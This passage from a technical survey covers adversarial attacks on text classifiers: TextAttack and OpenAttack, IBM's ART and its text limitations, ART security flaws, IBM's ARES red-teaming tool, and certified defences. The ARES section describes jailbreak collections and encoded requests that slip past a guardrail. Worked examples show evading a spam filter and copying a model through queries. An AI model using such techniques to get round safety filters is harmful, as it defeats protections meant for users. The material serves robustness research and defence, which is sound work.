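Later versions of TextAttack may also give different results. According to the release notes, version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made masked-model attacks try the least probable words first, and another that made the program report too few queries. Version 0.3.7 fixed a problem with PWWS and changed the faster genetic attack to match its paper. A TextAttack result is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

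### Comparing attacks fairly

The documentation advises against comparing recipes directly, because each one uses the constraints from its own paper. In the 2020 printouts, `bae` requires a cosine of at least 0.936 between the sentence vectors, while `bert-attack` requires only 0.2, which allows an angle of up to 78°. `pwws` and `pso` don't test similarity at all. The documentation also warns users to check the quality of the altered texts, for the reasons given in the previous section.

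Users who want a fair comparison can build both attacks from the same components and change only one. This command attacks the same BERT classifier with beam search, using the minimum word similarity of 0.9 that Morris and colleagues derived from human judgments:

`textattack attack --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100 --goal-function untargeted-classification --transformation word-swap-embedding --constraints repeat stopword embedding^min_cos_sim=0.9 --search-method beam-search^beam_width=4`

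Rerunning the attack with `--search-method greedy` would show what the wider beam adds. Yoo and colleagues benchmarked search methods in much the same way.

### Victim models

TextAttack can attack a model built with any software because it calls the model through a small piece of code called a model wrapper. TextAttack's design notes define a model as "anything that takes string input(s) and returns a prediction". The wrapper takes a list of texts, converts them to whatever format the model needs, and returns the model's outputs, which for a classifier are usually one score per label.

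The library has ready-made wrappers for PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models. Users can write a wrapper for anything else, including a commercial service that accepts text over the internet. A wrapper is enough for attacks that only query the model, but `hotflip` and `a2t` also need the model's gradients, which a wrapper for a remote service can't supply.

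The library also comes with victim models (82 as of October 2020), including LSTMs, convolutional networks, and BERT and similar models. Together they cover all nine tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and common datasets for classification, translation and summarisation. Researchers can use them to compare attacks on the same model.

### Data augmentation

The transformations and constraints can also produce extra training data. The command `textattack augment` takes a file of labelled texts and writes altered copies with the same labels. It needs no victim model, goal function or search, since it accepts any edit that passes the constraints. Users set the share of words to change and the number of copies per text.

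TextAttack provides eight augmentation recipes. Among them, `wordnet` and `embedding` replace words with near-synonyms, `charswap` adds typos, and `checklist` changes names, places and numbers. `eda` randomly inserts, substitutes and deletes words. `back_trans` translates a text into another language and back, and `back_transcription` converts it to speech and back.

In Morris and colleagues' experiment, augmentation made a convolutional network more accurate on film reviews when there was little training data. `eda` and `embedding` helped most when there were very few examples.

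The documentation's examples show that the copies can be poor. The `embedding` recipe turned "it's a mystery how the movie could be released in this condition" into "it's a enigma how the film wo be releases in this condition". It also turned "What I cannot create" into "What I significant create", even though it requires a word similarity of at least 0.8. A classifier may still learn something from such texts, but reading a sample before using them is sensible.

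TextAttack can also train models, either on augmented texts or on adversarial examples that it regenerates during training. The section on defences covers how well this works.

### Prompts for language models

Version 0.3.10 added a prompt-augmentation pipeline for large language models. It uses one of the augmentation recipes to write several variants of a prompt, sends each to a language model and returns the answers. The model can come from Hugging Face or OpenAI, or the user can supply one.

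The documentation gives an example with Flan-T5 small, a language model from Google. The prompt asks the model to classify "This movie is great!" as positive or negative. The pipeline produced three variants by replacing "movie" with "film" or "great" with "fabulous" or "wonderful", and the model answered "positive" for all three.

This pipeline checks whether a model's answers are stable under a few arbitrary edits, but it isn't an attack. It has no goal function, so it doesn't compare the model's output with the correct answer or measure whether an edit brought the model closer to an error. It also has no search method, so it never builds on a promising edit. Three correct answers out of three are therefore weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker with a few hundred queries.

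The augmentation recipe can also change the instructions in the prompt, which may make a different answer reasonable. To prevent this, a user could protect the instructions with a TextAttack constraint that keeps chosen phrases unchanged.

To search for failures in a language model, a user can write a model wrapper that puts each text in a classification prompt and converts the answer into a score for each label. The ordinary recipes then work as they would on BERT. But if the model returns only a label, these recipes have no probabilities to guide the search. TextAttack has had a goal function for hard-label access since version 0.3.9, but none of its recipes implements the hard-label attacks by Maheshwary et al., Liu et al. or Guo et al.

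### Gaps, and a comparison with OpenAttack

Most of the library's resources are for English, including the counter-fitted vectors and the default list of function words. The library also has recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese, but they have no command-line names, so users have to call them from Python. The French and Spanish recipes replace words with WordNet synonyms and swap names and places. The Chinese recipe uses HowNet and a masked language model, and it also replaces characters with ones that look or sound similar.

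The collection also reflects the research of about 2018 to 2021. Its most recent published attack is `leap`, from 2023. It has no recipes for GBDA, universal triggers or rewriting by a large language model, and the built-in victim models mostly date from the same period or earlier. Users can load a newer classifier from Hugging Face, but a study that relies on the defaults measures the robustness of models that few people would choose today.

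OpenAttack (Zeng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2021) is the closest alternative. It has 15 attacks, many of which are also in TextAttack, such as TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the particle swarm attack. It doesn't require every attack to fit the same four parts, so it can include methods that don't edit one word at a time, such as universal triggers and the syntactically controlled paraphrase network by Iyyer and colleagues. It has supported both Chinese and English from early on.

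TextAttack's stricter structure makes it easier to change one component and keep the rest, so it is better for finding out why one attack outperforms another. OpenAttack is more useful for comparing word substitution with paraphrase or a fixed trigger. The caution about constraints also applies to OpenAttack, because its attacks follow papers that set their own rules for an acceptable edit.

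## What the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides for text

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library for attacking and defending many kinds of machine-learning models. It covers more types of attack than TextAttack, but none of the evasion attacks in its documentation replaces words or characters in a text. Teams that work on text can still use it to test numeric features, look for poisoned training data, or check what a classifier reveals about its training texts.

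IBM released ART in April 2018. Nicolae and Sinn (2018) introduced it in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* with a photograph of a giant panda that a neural network labelled as a capuchin monkey because of added noise too faint for people to see. Later that year, IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* described the library as mainly for visual recognition systems. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, version 1.0 extended it to conventional models and tabular data.

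In 2020, IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, along with its toolkits for fairness and explainability. LF AI (2020) announced the transfer that September. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for part of the work on ART, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*.

IBM Research lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference as the four threats that ART covers. Extraction means stealing a model by querying it, and inference here means attacking the privacy of the training data, which is unrelated to natural language inference.

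### How ART connects a model to an attack

The user first puts the model inside a wrapper, called an estimator in ART. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe what a classifier's wrapper contains. These are the parts that matter most to an attack:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `input_shape` | the shape of one input, such as (3, 32, 32) for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels |
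| `clip_values` | the smallest and largest values an input number may have, such as 0 and 1 |
| `predict` | returns a score for each label |
| `loss_gradient` | returns the rate at which the loss changes with each input number |
| `class_gradient` | returns the rate at which each label's score changes with each input number |

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on images, uses these parts as follows:

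1. Call `loss_gradient` on the current input.
2. Move every number by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a number is now further than a limit ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. If a number is outside `clip_values`, move it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and return the result.

PGD's code doesn't depend on which software runs the model or what the input numbers represent, so the same code can attack a PyTorch network or a scikit-learn logistic regression. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation, every evasion attack has a `generate` method that takes an array of numbers and returns another array. ART also checks that the model's wrapper suits the attack, so a gradient attack can't be used with a wrapper that only makes predictions.

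PGD has counterparts to the four parts of a TextAttack attack. Its transformation adds a number to each input value, its search method follows the gradient, and its goal is a wrong label. The main difference is that ART's constraint limits the size of the change, while TextAttack's constraints are meant to check whether the change preserves meaning and grammar.

The size of a change can be measured as the largest change to a single number (the L∞ norm), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), the straight-line distance (L2), or the count of numbers changed (L0). L0 is the closest to a perturbation rate, but it doesn't measure whether a word was replaced with a synonym or an antonym.

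Nicolae and colleagues assume for most of their paper that an input is an image with a width, a height and colour channels. Text has to become an array first, and there are three common ways to do this:

- Word counts give one number per dictionary word. ART can attack them, but it may return fractions of a word.
- Token IDs give each token's position in the vocabulary, which is how BERT receives text. The IDs are only labels. Token 2,001 needn't be any closer in meaning to token 2,000 than to token 9,000, so adding a small amount to an ID makes no sense.
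- Embeddings are already lists of numbers. A user can wrap the part of BERT that processes them and let ART change them, but rounding the results back to tokens often undoes the attack.

### The documented evasion attacks

In June 2026 the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox listed 56 evasion attacks, counting versions of the same attack for different software. They fall roughly into these groups:

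| What the attack changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| any array of numbers, using gradients | Fast Gradient Method, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner |
| any array of numbers, using queries | Zeroth-Order Optimization (ZOO), HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT |
| images and video | Adversarial Patch, Spatial Transformations, LaserAttack, Over The Air Flickering |
| sound | Carlini and Wagner ASR, Imperceptible ASR |
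| tables of data, or inputs to one type of model | LowProFool, Decision Tree Attack |
| program files | Malware Gradient Descent |

Several of the image attacks can't apply to text. For example, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* reference page says that Adversarial Patch expects images or videos as input, and lists settings for how far the attack may rotate and shrink a patch.

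The attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR) involve text only as the output. The attacker alters a recording so that the system transcribes it wrongly.

Malware Gradient Descent is the ART attack closest to an attack on text, because a program file is a sequence of discrete bytes, much as a text is a sequence of discrete tokens. It adds bytes where they don't affect how the program runs. The nearest equivalent in text is the invisible characters that Boucher and colleagues used, but ART's attack has no rules for writing them.

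Later releases haven't filled the gap. NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0* lists a new attack on object detectors, and its *ART 1.19.0* lists two more evasion attacks, neither of which edits text. The project's description lists support for "all data types" and names images, tables, audio and video, but not text. In describing the threat, Nicolae and colleagues include texts among the inputs an adversary might modify, but none of the attacks in their paper edits words.

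The security textbook that contains Packt's *NLP evasion attacks with BERT using TextAttack* also uses ART to attack image classifiers, then switches to TextAttack for sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

### An example with word counts

Suppose that a simple spam filter counts three words and blocks a message if this score is above zero:

score = 1.0 × free − 1.5 × meeting + 0.2 × invoice − 1.3

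The message "Free invoice software, free forever" contains "free" twice, "meeting" zero times and "invoice" once. Its score is 2.0 − 0 + 0.2 − 1.3 = 0.9, so the filter blocks it.

The Fast Gradient Method takes a single step and moves each number by the same amount. The gradient of the score is (1.0, −1.5, 0.2), so the attack lowers the counts of "free" and "invoice" and raises the count of "meeting". The table shows the result of a step of 0.4, together with a simple edit that a spammer could make by hand:

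| Version | free | meeting | invoice | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | spam |
| after the gradient step | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.18 | not spam |
| gradient step, rounded | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | spam |
| original with "meeting" added | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | not spam |

ART would treat the gradient step as a success, but the step gives "free" a count of 1.6, which no real message can have. Rounding the counts to whole numbers restores their original values and the original label.

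The filter is still easy to evade by adding the single word "meeting", the kind of attack Lowd and Meek used on real spam filters. But the limit on step size can hide this weakness. A step of ε lowers the score by ε × (1.0 + 1.5 + 0.2) = 2.7ε, so the label changes only if ε is more than one third. The default limit in ART's AutoAttack, which runs several attacks in turn, is 0.3. Within that limit the score can't fall below 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so every attack on this message would fail. Adding "meeting" exceeds the limit because it changes one count by a whole unit.

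The same kind of test can also make a filter look much weaker than it is. Suppose a larger filter has 5,000 harmless words, each with a weight of −0.01. Raising each word's count by 0.1 lowers the score by 5, but a spammer would have to add 500 of those words to get the same effect.

A success rate from ART on word counts is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the success rate of a real text attack, because the two attacks change the counts differently. An attack with a small L∞ limit makes slight changes to many counts, whereas an attacker who writes messages can change a few counts by a lot.

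### Why the query-only attacks don't solve the problem

ART can also attack a model without access to its gradients. Its black-box wrapper takes a Python function that returns predictions, so it could in principle connect to a commercial spam filter. But the attacks still work by making small numeric changes.

ZOO, for example, estimates each gradient by raising and lowering one number slightly. With 2.01 occurrences of "free", the example filter gives a score of 0.91, and with 1.99 it gives 0.89. Dividing the 0.02 difference in score by the 0.02 difference in count gives the weight of 1.0. This works if the function accepts word counts, but a service that accepts only messages can't receive 2.01 copies of a word. If the function rounds the counts first, both queries give 0.9, so the estimated gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

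HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack need only the predicted label. Like Maheshwary and colleagues' hard-label attack on text, they begin with a mislabelled input and move it towards the original. But they look for points between the two inputs, and a point halfway between two messages, such as an advertisement and a note about a meeting, is not a message.

### What a text team can still use

ART is most useful for classifiers whose inputs are numbers to begin with. A spam filter, for example, might use the number of links, the age of the sender's domain and the hour of sending alongside the text. An attacker may control some of these numbers and can change them gradually. ART can show which small changes would flip the decision. Its wrappers cover common scikit-learn models such as logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.

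A team can also stress-test a filter using word counts and other text features, provided it doesn't treat the result as an attack success rate. For example, it could compare two versions of the filter by the smallest change to those features that flips each one's labels. If that change is much smaller for the new version, the team has a reason to run a proper text attack on it.

The tools for the other three threats depend less on small changes to the input:

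**Poisoning.** To test a defence against poisoning, a team can add a trigger phrase to some training texts, mislabel them, and check whether the defence finds them. One of ART's defences examines the activations, the numbers inside the network, for all training examples with the same label. The network assigns that label to texts with the trigger for a different reason than it does to the others, so their activations may form a separate cluster. The defence can work on text because it groups activations instead of words.

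In an **extraction** attack, the attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its outputs. The simplest models can be copied without training. If the attacker can see the example filter's scores, four queries are enough to copy it completely. An empty message gives the constant, −1.3. Messages containing only "free", "meeting" or "invoice" score −0.3, −2.8 and −1.1, and subtracting the constant gives the three weights. Copying a neural network takes far more queries and the result is only approximate, but the attacker can then use the copy as the substitute model for a gradient-based text attack.

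Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker can look for unusually high confidence. This matters for a classifier trained on patients' notes or private messages. The attacker can work from the model's outputs, so they don't have to edit the text. According to the release notes for version 1.17.0, ART supports black-box membership inference without the true labels, which an outsider often lacks.

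The team still has to convert its texts to arrays and write a wrapper for the model. ART's defences that clean up an input before classification are less useful, because they include JPEG, MP3 and video compression but no spellchecker or Unicode filter.

### Hugging Face models and the missing language wrapper

ART has a wrapper for Hugging Face models, but the notebook that demonstrates it is about models "which act over images", so the wrapper is not evidence that ART can attack BERT. The notebook loads image classifiers, gives the input shape as (3, 32, 32), and sets the permitted input range to 0 to 1.

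The notebook runs PGD on 100 small photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The attack cut the accuracy of a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to BERT's, from 98% to 1%. It cut a second transformer's accuracy from 92% to 6%, and an older convolutional network's from 89% to 8%. These results don't show how well the same architecture would classify text with altered words.

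In January 2024 the IBM developer f4str proposed a wrapper for language models in *Hugging Face Language Models Implementation*. The wrapper took a model and its tokenizer and returned the model's output. It didn't support training or loss gradients, which f4str planned to add later, so ART's gradient attacks couldn't have used it. The proposal included no new attacks.

The proposal, meant for version 1.18, was still open in May 2024. The release notes for 1.18.0, 1.19.0 and 1.20.0 don't mention it. The documentation's list of modules doesn't include it either, though that list also leaves out the Hugging Face image wrapper, which does exist. The language wrapper was probably never released. Even if it was, it would only let ART run a language model but not attack it.

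### Releases and security flaws

In June 2026, the newest version of ART was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The page counted 27,716 downloads in the previous 30 days. Recent development has continued to focus on images. Version 1.20.0 added a new robustness score and support for newer versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. It also dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older machine-learning frameworks that the documentation still listed a year later.

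On 12 May 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published three records of security flaws in ART. All three affect versions up to and including 1.20.1, and all are in the component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) concerns the settings for the loss function and the optimiser. ART passes them to Python's `eval()`, which runs any code it receives.
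- NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* (2026) describes the same mistake with `clip_values` and `input_shape`. A user is supposed to enter something like "(3, 32, 32)", but an attacker could enter a command.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) concerns model files. ART loads them without a restriction that blocks hidden code, so a malicious file can take over the computer that tests it.

releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* gives each flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version in July 2026.

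The risk depends on how a team uses ART. A researcher who only calls the attacks from a notebook doesn't run the Kubeflow scripts, but a company that lets customers upload models for automatic testing could be in serious danger. Until a fix is released, the safest choice is to avoid the Kubeflow component, or at least to accept settings and model files only from trusted people.

### ARES, IBM's tool for language models

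IBM has put its tests for language models in a separate tool, the AI Robustness Evaluation System (ARES). Its developers include Ambrish Rawat, who also worked on ART. IBM's *ARES documentation* describes it as a framework for automated red-teaming, which means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. A test has four parts:

- The target is the model or application under test.
- The goals are the failures to look for, such as harmful answers or leaked personal data.
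- The strategy is the method of attack.
- The evaluation decides whether the attack worked, for example by searching for phrases that signal a refusal or by asking another language model.

The PyPI page for the AI Robustness Evaluation System (ARES) lists 19 plugins. Some contain attacks, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient and collections of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Others connect ARES to existing test tools or to different models. The introductory example sends harmful requests to a small Qwen model and checks whether it refuses.

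ARES works directly with text, so it avoids ART's problem with fractional words. But most of its tests don't measure evasion. A jailbreak can be any text that gets a harmful answer, and ARES has no separate component like TextAttack's constraints to check that an edit preserved the meaning.

The two kinds of test overlap when the target is a guardrail, a classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers. One of the ARES examples tests Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail, with jailbreaks, encoded text and conversations that gradually become harmful. An encoded request that is still harmful but gets past the guardrail is an evasion attack in the ordinary sense.

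### ART and TextAttack by task

TextAttack is the better starting point for most work on text classifiers. ART is useful when the threat is something other than edited text, or when the classifier also takes numeric inputs.

| Task | ART | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words or characters in a text | no documented attack | its main purpose |
| Attack images, sound or tables of data | yes | no |
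| Test the numeric features of a text classifier | yes | no |
| Check that an edit is acceptable | limits the size of the numeric change | tests similarity, part of speech, grammar and other properties |
| Attack a model through queries alone | yes, if the model accepts numeric arrays | yes, if the model accepts text |
| Test for poisoned training data | yes | no |
| Copy a model through queries | yes | no |
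| Test the privacy of training data | yes | no |
| Create extra training data | noise and mixtures, mainly for images | altered texts |
| Train a model on adversarial examples | yes, with numeric arrays | yes, with texts |
| Train for certified robustness | yes, with numeric arrays | no |
| Work with large language models | no wrapper in the release notes; IBM offers ARES | prompt variants, and attacks through a custom wrapper |

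## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can train a classifier on attacked texts, prove that certain edits can't change the label it gives, or screen each text before trusting the label. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) observes that later attacks routinely break published defences. A fair test therefore lets the attacker adapt, either by searching against the defended model or by designing an attack around how the defence works.

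### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower the average loss L on the training texts. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed edit of each text:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Computing the inner maximum means attacking the model. For text, A(x) is too large to compute the maximum exactly, so the trainer runs an ordinary attack and uses the examples it finds.

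Adversarial training can be much slower for text than for images. An adversarial image takes only a few gradient steps to make, so the trainer can generate new ones for every small batch. Finding one adversarial text can take tens of thousands of runs of the model, and many attacks also need a sentence encoder or a masked language model, which uses memory needed for training. In one experiment, a genetic attack took over three hours for 1,000 film reviews. At that rate, attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take more than 60 hours, and the examples become outdated as the model's weights change.

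TextAttack's training command therefore attacks the whole training set only from time to time and trains on the altered texts in place of the originals. Morris and colleagues tried this on an LSTM that classifies short film reviews. The table gives its accuracy, and an epoch is one pass through the training set:

| Trained on | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | BAE | Pruthi and colleagues' typos |
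|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original texts | 77.30% | 2.23% | 23.46% | 25.51% | 59.01% |
| DeepWordBug's texts, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 13.42% | 44.74% | 32.77% | 58.28% |
| TextFooler's texts, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 29.63% | 40.09% | 39.36% | 52.60% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, and it also helped against DeepWordBug and BAE. But accuracy on unmodified text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is probably because the model was no longer trained on the original texts, and because many of TextFooler's edits change the meaning, so the old label is sometimes wrong for the new text.

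The typo attack's success rate fell from 24% to 15%, but the classifier got fewer reviews right under attack than before because it had become less accurate on unaltered reviews.

### A2T

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T, a method that took less computation and avoided most of this damage. A2T keeps the original texts and weights the loss on original and altered texts equally. It generates new examples once per epoch instead of once per batch, and only enough to equal 20% of the training set.

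The attack is also faster, because it ranks words by their gradients instead of deleting each one. It sums the absolute values of the gradient for each word's vector, so a word with the gradient (1, −2) scores 3. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Changing only the ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T, which also uses a smaller similarity model, took 5,988 seconds.

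The next table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT with and without A2T training:

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | MR, ordinary | MR, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |

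Clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets. On IMDB, the training helped against every attack. On the shorter MR reviews, it lowered the success rates of A2T and the particle swarm attack by about 8 percentage points each, but barely changed those of BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often after the training (57.9%, up from 55.9%).

A variant that takes its substitute words from a masked language model lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets that Yoo and Qi used. They suspect that it makes more edits that change a text's meaning, which puts wrongly labelled examples in the training set.

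An adversarially trained model can look much more robust when tested on old adversarial examples than when attacked directly. The A2T-trained BERT correctly labelled 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler searched for new alterations against the trained model, it succeeded on 66%. Training had removed the weaknesses that the old examples exploited, but the new search found others. Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy, so a new search against the trained model is already a reasonable test of how it withstands an informed attacker.

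### Interval bounds

A certificate proves that no edit in a defined set can change a classifier's prediction on a given text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word at once, each with any of up to eight near neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, subject to a language-model check. A typical IMDB review then has about 10³¹ variants.

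Giving all near-synonyms the same vector to remove the problem would also merge words that mean different things, because each word has its own neighbours and chains of neighbours soon connect them. Jia and colleagues found that one group would contain 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each number in the network could take. Suppose a word and its two substitutes have these vectors, and a neuron computes 2 × (first number) − (second number) − 0.3:

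| Word | Vector | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| original | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| first substitute | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 |
| second substitute | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 |

The first number lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. The neuron's output is highest when the number with a positive weight is at the top of its range and the number with a negative weight is at the bottom, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.0. The reverse gives the lowest output, 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If a positive output means a positive review, no substitution can change the label, because even the lowest output is positive.

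The method is safe but overestimates the range of outputs. The real outputs run from 0.4 to 0.7, while the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.0 because it includes combinations, such as (0.4, 0.4), that don't correspond to any word. If the constant were −0.5 instead of −0.3, all three words would still give a positive output, but the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.8 and the proof would fail.

Each layer computes its intervals from those of the layer before. The method certifies a text if the correct label wins even in the worst case that the final intervals allow. This almost never happens with an ordinarily trained network, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to lower both the usual loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. They also let the network reshape the word vectors so that the intervals fit more tightly. Without that step, they could certify at most 52.2% of the IMDB reviews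 in their development set.

A convolutional network trained with interval bound propagation was provably correct on every allowed variant of 74.2% of test reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of reviews were robust but lacked a proof. Under the same attack, a normally trained network was 7.9% accurate, and one trained on random substitutions was 35.2% accurate. Checking 1,000 certificates took five seconds.

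Knowing the model's weights does not help an attacker whose edits stay within the certified set. However, training this way lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each epoch took two to four times as long. The intervals also widen from layer to layer. An LSTM reached only 63.0% certified accuracy, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use for BERT.

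### Voting over random substitutions

Randomized smoothing doesn't use the network's internals. The defender makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If an attacker's edit can change only a limited share of these labels, a large enough majority guarantees that the returned label stays the same.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the variants by replacing each word with a random one from a pool of up to 100 related words. The pools of two synonyms overlap heavily. If a word and its synonym share 90 of their 100 pool words, swapping one for the other changes at most 10% of the random draws, and swapping two such words changes at most 1 − 0.9² = 19%. No label can then gain or lose more than 19 percentage points of the vote. If the vote on the original text is 80% to 15%, the worst case is 61% to 34%, and the label holds. If it is 65%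 to 35%, the worst case is 46% to 54%, so the label cannot be certified.

The defender estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for BERT. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against any combination of substitutions from their synonym table. With a smaller convolutional network, the same method certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

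The pool size determines the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On IMDB with the convolutional network, pools of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. With pools of 1,000, the figures fell to 67.5% and 65.1% because the variants differed too much from the original.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker uses the defender's synonym table, which pairs two words only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. TextFooler accepts similarities down to 0.5, and other attacks find substitutes with WordNet or BERT. An attacker who knows the table can choose a substitute that isn't in it.

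### Voting over masked copies

RanMASK, described in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), makes no assumption about synonyms. It hides random words instead of replacing them. In the paper's example, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The defender makes five copies of the altered sentence, each showing three of its five words. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the final label is positive.

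The certificate depends on how often a changed word stays visible. If the text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d, then the share of copies showing at least one changed word is:

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. For a 40-word news item with 90% of the words masked, k = 4. Δ, the share of masked copies that still contain a changed word, is then 19% for two changed words and 43% for five. In the worst case, the votes from all of these copies switch, so the correct label needs more than 69% of the original votes to survive two changes and more than 93% to survive five. Zeng and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by counting only the affected copies that originally voted for the correct label.

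RanMASK certified more than half of the news items in AG News against changes to any five words, and more than half of the film reviews in SST-2 against changes to any two. The changes can be synonyms, typos or unrelated words. Heavy masking lowers accuracy. According to *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK's accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. The typical certificate covered one word at the lower masking rate and five at the higher.

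One inserted word voids the certificate, because the formula assumes that the text keeps its length. CLARE and BAE both insert words. Huang and colleagues' method, CERT-ED, deletes random words instead of masking them, and its certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. If the defender deletes each word with probability p, and the top two labels get vote shares a and b, the number of edits covered is:

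r = log_p [ (2 + b − a) / 2 ], rounded down

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the bound is log₀.₉(0.55) ≈ 5.7, so the certificate covers up to five edits.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with RoBERTa. The table gives clean accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of edits covered:

| Dataset | Average length | No defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.9% (2) | 93.3% (2) |
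| IMDB | 231 words | 93.5% | 86.9% (2) | 88.3% (2) |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7% (6) | 97.8% (6) |
| Satirical news | 385 words | 94.2% | 90.1% (7) | 92.1% (8) |

These guarantees cover few changes compared with real attacks. TextFooler changes about 13 words in an average IMDB review, and Lowd and Meek's spammer added 30 or more words to an email. The guarantees also take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier 1,000 times for each prediction and 4,000 times for each certificate.

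For sentiment, a much larger guarantee wouldn't be desirable, because a certificate that covers changes to any two words already covers replacing "good" with "terrible", which should change the label. Six words seldom decide whether an email is spam, which may be why spam certificates are larger and come with almost no loss of accuracy.

Beyond the certified number of edits, the vote may still resist attacks, but this depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a classifier that masks words at random. It resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy per answer and became more vulnerable as it averaged more copies. The paper concludes that much of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attack. A single random copy gives a noisy score, which makes the attack's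 ranking of words by importance unreliable. An attacker who knows this can submit the same text several times and average the scores.

Huang and colleagues ran five attacks directly against the defended models and five more by transfer. CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 combinations of attack and dataset, though results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK against MAYA, an attack that can paraphrase phrases as well as swap words, and RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8%. These results don't contradict the certificates, since such attacks can change more words than the certificates cover. *RobustMask* (2025) has since applied the masking vote to models that rank documents.

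### S-GBT

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, June 2026) reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. Its training method penalises both how steeply the network's output can change as the word vectors move and how quickly that slope can change. GBM, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, penalises only the slope.

For a network with one input number, the bound on the change in output is:

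change ≤ M|δ| + ½T|δ|²

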